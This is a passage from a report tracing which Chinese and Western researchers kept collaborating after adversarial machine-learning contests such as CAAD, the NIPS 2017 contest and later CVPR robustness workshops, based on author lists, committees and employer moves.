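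| Xie, Vikash Sehwag, Yingwei Li | Beihang group | CVPR workshop, 2023 | Not established | Not established |

### The two book chapters

Google's organizers and Tsinghua's winners wrote up the NIPS 2017 contest together in a chapter dated 31 March 2018. GeekPwn announced CAAD 16 days later and opened registration on 10 May, so CAAD can't have led to the chapter. The chapter may instead have influenced CAAD, since Kurakin, Goodfellow and Zhu had already published together when GeekPwn assembled its panel.

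The chapter by Kurakin and colleagues lists 23 authors, with the three organizers first and then the teams, starting with six people from Tsinghua and five from the team that placed second in defense. It describes the contest and then several of the leading entries, so each team probably wrote about its own method. Zhu and Alan Yuille, whose students had competed, appear with their teams.

Such a list is weak evidence of a partnership, since it also connects Google with the Japanese company Preferred Networks and a Sony employee in Sweden only because they had done well in the contest.

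The chapter on the Adversarial Vision Challenge, published in 2020, follows the same custom. Its five Tsinghua authors were all contestants, while Kurakin was an organizer. According to *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the organizers invited the top three entrants in each track to describe their approaches. Kurakin and Yinpeng Dong are the only people who co-wrote both chapters, and Zhu did not co-write the second.

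This contact dates from 2018, although the paper was published in 2020. The challenge ran from July to 1 November 2018, overlapping with CAAD, and its organizers announced the results on 9 November. The Tsinghua researchers already had a link to Kurakin before CAAD, since Dong had been on the winning team in 2017.

Kurakin has no known later contest with a Chinese partner. A job change doesn't explain this, at least for the first years, because the 2020 chapter still lists him at Google Brain. It is unclear whether a job change affected Goodfellow's involvement.

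### Song and Zhu in 2021

The June 2021 CVPR workshop is the clearest case of two people from CAAD's panel working together again in a Chinese–Western collaboration. CVPR lists Song and Zhu as faculty organizers and Song as the speaker for the opening remarks. Yash Sharma, who won both of CAAD's attack tracks, was on the program committee.

CAAD may have helped bring this about, but Song and Zhu had an earlier connection. Kurakin and colleagues list the December 2017 NIPS session, where Song introduced the subject and Zhu's students Dong and Pang presented the winning attack and defense with Fangzhou Liao.

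The two sides also had practical reasons to work together in 2021. Song and Bo Li had run a similar workshop in 2019, apparently without a contest, and Alibaba wanted to attach its contest series to a leading conference. Tsinghua had recent winners who could design the tasks. Combining the workshop and the contest would have made sense even if CAAD had never taken place, though none of the organizers has published an account that confirms this.

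Their cooperation did not extend to writing up the contests. Of the workshop's organizers, only those from Tsinghua and Alibaba co-wrote the contest reports.

No joint research by Song and Zhu has been confirmed either. The nearest example is an abstract on poisoning and backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training so that it later misbehaves. The ArtofRobust Workshop accepted it for an oral presentation in June 2022. Four of its five authors were at Berkeley, including Song and Xinyun Chen, who had been a student organizer in 2021. The fifth, Yang Bai, was at Tsinghua. The listing doesn't connect Bai to Zhu's group or show how the authors divided the work.

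Two other organizers of the 2021 workshop may also have worked together later. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites a January 2026 safety report on several AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The report's authors include a Hui Xue and a Bo Li. Its first author, Xingjun Ma, shares a name with a member of the 2021 program committee, which makes it more likely that Xue and Li are the organizers. But both their names are common and the citation doesn't list employers, so the match is unconfirmed.

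### Tsinghua's other partners

Zhu's colleagues also organized events with Western researchers who had no known role in CAAD. ICML's *A Blessing in Disguise* (2021), the page for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, lists seven organizers:

| Institution | Organizers |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Hang Su, Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang |
| University of Michigan | Shuo Feng, Henry Liu |
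| UC Berkeley | Dan Hendrycks |
| University of Tübingen | Francesco Croce |

Song and Zhu are not on the ICML list. Su and Dong were organizing the CVPR workshop with Song in the same year, though, and Hendrycks was also at Berkeley. The Tsinghua group therefore had several Western contacts and didn't depend on the people GeekPwn had brought in.

The ICML event shares a website with a workshop and contest held in February 2022 at AAAI, another AI conference. AAAI (2022) describes a contest in which entrants submitted training data, consisting of up to 50,000 labelled images in the format of the CIFAR-10 collection, along with settings such as the number of training rounds. The organizers trained two standard classifiers on each submission and measured how many secret test images the classifiers labelled correctly. The best 50 entrants went on to a second stage, in which they could no longer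 change their data and the organizers used different classifiers and a new secret test set.

This contest reversed the usual format, in which the data are fixed and entrants improve a program. Entrants could include adversarial examples in their data, as adversarial training does, but had to make the data useful for models they had not seen. It is unclear who organized the contest and whether any organizer worked at a Western institution, so the contest can't count as a confirmed later collaboration.

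Croce worked with another Chinese group. His biography for the University of Mannheim's *Workshop on Reliability of Vision and Multi-Modal Models in the Real World* lists him as an organizer of both the ICML workshop and the 2022 CVPR workshop, "The Art of Robustness". He was then at Tübingen, so the 2022 committee included at least one organizer from a Western university. He was also on the 2023 committee with Aishan Liu and Xianglong Liu of Beihang. It isn't known whether his work with Tsinghua led to the invitation from Beihang's group.

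### At Beihang, the research came first

The most durable collaboration began with a paper published in September 2021, nine months before the group's first CVPR contest, held at the 2022 workshop. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) examines how a model's design and training affect its resistance to adversarial examples and other disturbances.

Eight of its twelve authors are the eight people who later served on the 2023, 2025 and 2026 workshop committees: Song, Xinyun Chen, Yuille, Philip Torr of Oxford, Aishan Liu, Xianglong Liu, Jiakai Wang and Dacheng Tao. The other four were at Beihang and SenseTime.

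Tang and colleagues trained 49 existing designs with the same settings, so that any difference in robustness would come from the design. They added about 1,200 networks whose designs came from an automated search. In separate tests they kept the design fixed and varied more than ten training techniques, including adversarial training.

They then tested the models on ImageNet with nine attacks, each at three strengths. For attacks that limit the change to each colour value, the limits were 0.5, 2 and 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They combined the attacks in a worst-case measure, which resembles CAAD's all-or-nothing rule. They also tested the models on ordinary image corruption and on the small differences that arise when software decodes or resizes a picture differently.

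Among models of similar size and the same training, transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture to each other, resisted adversarial examples best. Convolutional networks such as ResNet, an older type that works from small neighbouring areas of a picture, handled ordinary corruption and software differences better. Larger models were usually more robust, except in some lightweight designs. These results compare model designs and sizes, while the contests mostly compared attacks and defenses on a few chosen models.

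Chinese researchers seem to have led the work. The four authors marked as equal contributors were at Beihang and SenseTime. The three corresponding authors, who answer questions about the paper, were at Beihang and JD.com. Song, Chen, Yuille and Torr may have advised on the experiments or helped with the writing, but the author notes don't include their roles, and their positions in the middle or near the end of the author list aren't enough to tell.

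This group did research together before it organized contests, so its contests can't have started the relationship. The CVPR workshop of June 2021 probably didn't start it either, because the organizers included Song and Chen but nobody from Beihang, and training this many models for a September paper must have taken some time.

CAAD is an even less likely origin. Yuille was on the team that won its defense track, but no Beihang researcher appears among its known organizers or leading teams. It is unclear how the Beihang researchers first met Song, Yuille and Torr.

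Beihang's group also organized other events at the time. *ADVM21 1st International Workshop on Adversarial Learning* (2021), a record on Beihang's research website, describes a workshop at ACM Multimedia, a conference on images, sound and video. The workshop's organizers hoped to hold it every year.

### Joint reports from 2025 and 2026

The later CVPR workshops produced contest reports with authors from both sides. *Pushing the Limits of Safety*, from June 2025, lists Song, Yuille, Torr, Chen and Juefei-Xu as authors alongside the Beihang organizers. A July 2026 report by Zhang and colleagues lists 50 authors, 29 as organizers and 21 as contestants.

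These reports list people from both sides as organizers, so they show a closer connection than the NIPS chapters do. But they don't show that both sides ran the contests. CVPR's *The 6th Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision* (2026) lists the workshop's organizers and the contest's chairs separately, and the report combines them.

| Role in 2026 | From Western institutions |
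|---|---|
| Contest chairs | Haotong Qin of ETH Zürich, out of 13 chairs |
| Workshop organizers only | Song, Yuille, Vishal Patel, Torr, Julia Karbing, Zhenfei Yin, Xinyun Chen |

So Song may be named on the report because she was on the workshop committee, though she could also have helped with the contest without being a chair. The Tsinghua and Alibaba organizers left the workshop's Western organizers off the author lists in 2021, while the Beihang group included them in 2026. This may reflect the two groups' habits rather than a change in how much the Western organizers did.

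### Moves between employers

Qin also shows how a change of job can make a contest look more international. He was at Beihang when the ArtofRobust Workshop accepted one of his papers in 2022, and he was one of the Beihang chairs of the 2023 contest, but by 2025 he was at ETH Zürich. Without this move, all 13 chairs of the 2026 contest might have come from Chinese institutions.

Chen was at Berkeley in 2021, at Google Brain in 2023 and at Meta in 2026. Each move added an employer to the committee list without adding a person. When Tao left JD.com for Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, a Chinese company dropped off the list, but Tao stayed on it.

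These moves explain much of which Western institutions were involved in 2026. Three of the five, Berkeley, Johns Hopkins and Oxford, had authors on the 2021 paper. Of the other two, Meta employed Chen and ETH employed Qin. The newer Western organizers, Patel, Karbing and Yin, came from Johns Hopkins and Oxford, where Yuille and Torr already worked, so the committee seems to have grown mainly through existing contacts.

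Supervision probably played a part too. Xie, a former student of Yuille's, joined the 2023 committee from UC Santa Cruz. Dong, from Zhu's group, worked with Song on the 2021 and 2026 workshops, although Zhu is not on any known committee after 2021. A professor's contacts can therefore pass to a student without the professor taking part again.

### What publications can't show

GeekPwn's staff are the hardest case to assess, because people who run a hacking contest have little reason to write academic papers with its judges. Kurakin could have checked the rules for CAAD 2019 or recommended a speaker by email without leaving a public trace. The lack of known joint papers is therefore weak evidence that contact stopped.

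A lack of joint papers is stronger evidence against collaboration for university researchers, because they normally publish their joint work. Even so, two professors may exchange advice, share unpublished data, host each other's students or abandon a project before it produces a paper. Companies also do security work that they never publish. When names are common, a search can wrongly credit two strangers with a collaboration, as might have happened with Hui Xue and Bo Li.

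There is no readily available public statement by Kurakin, Goodfellow, Song or Zhu on why they did or didn't continue working together. GeekPwn promised in November 2018 to "continue to promote new forms of competition", but did not say whether the three Western researchers would be involved. Its publicity for CAAD the following year named no Western partner.

The Beihang group has come closest to giving a reason. The 2026 workshop's website describes the event as "continuing the success" of five earlier ones, which it says attracted thousands of submissions and participants. CVPR also mentions cooperation between disciplines as an aim, and the pages for the ICML workshop and the 2021 CVPR workshop call for cooperation between fields such as computer vision and security. None of these texts gives cooperation between China and the West as a purpose.
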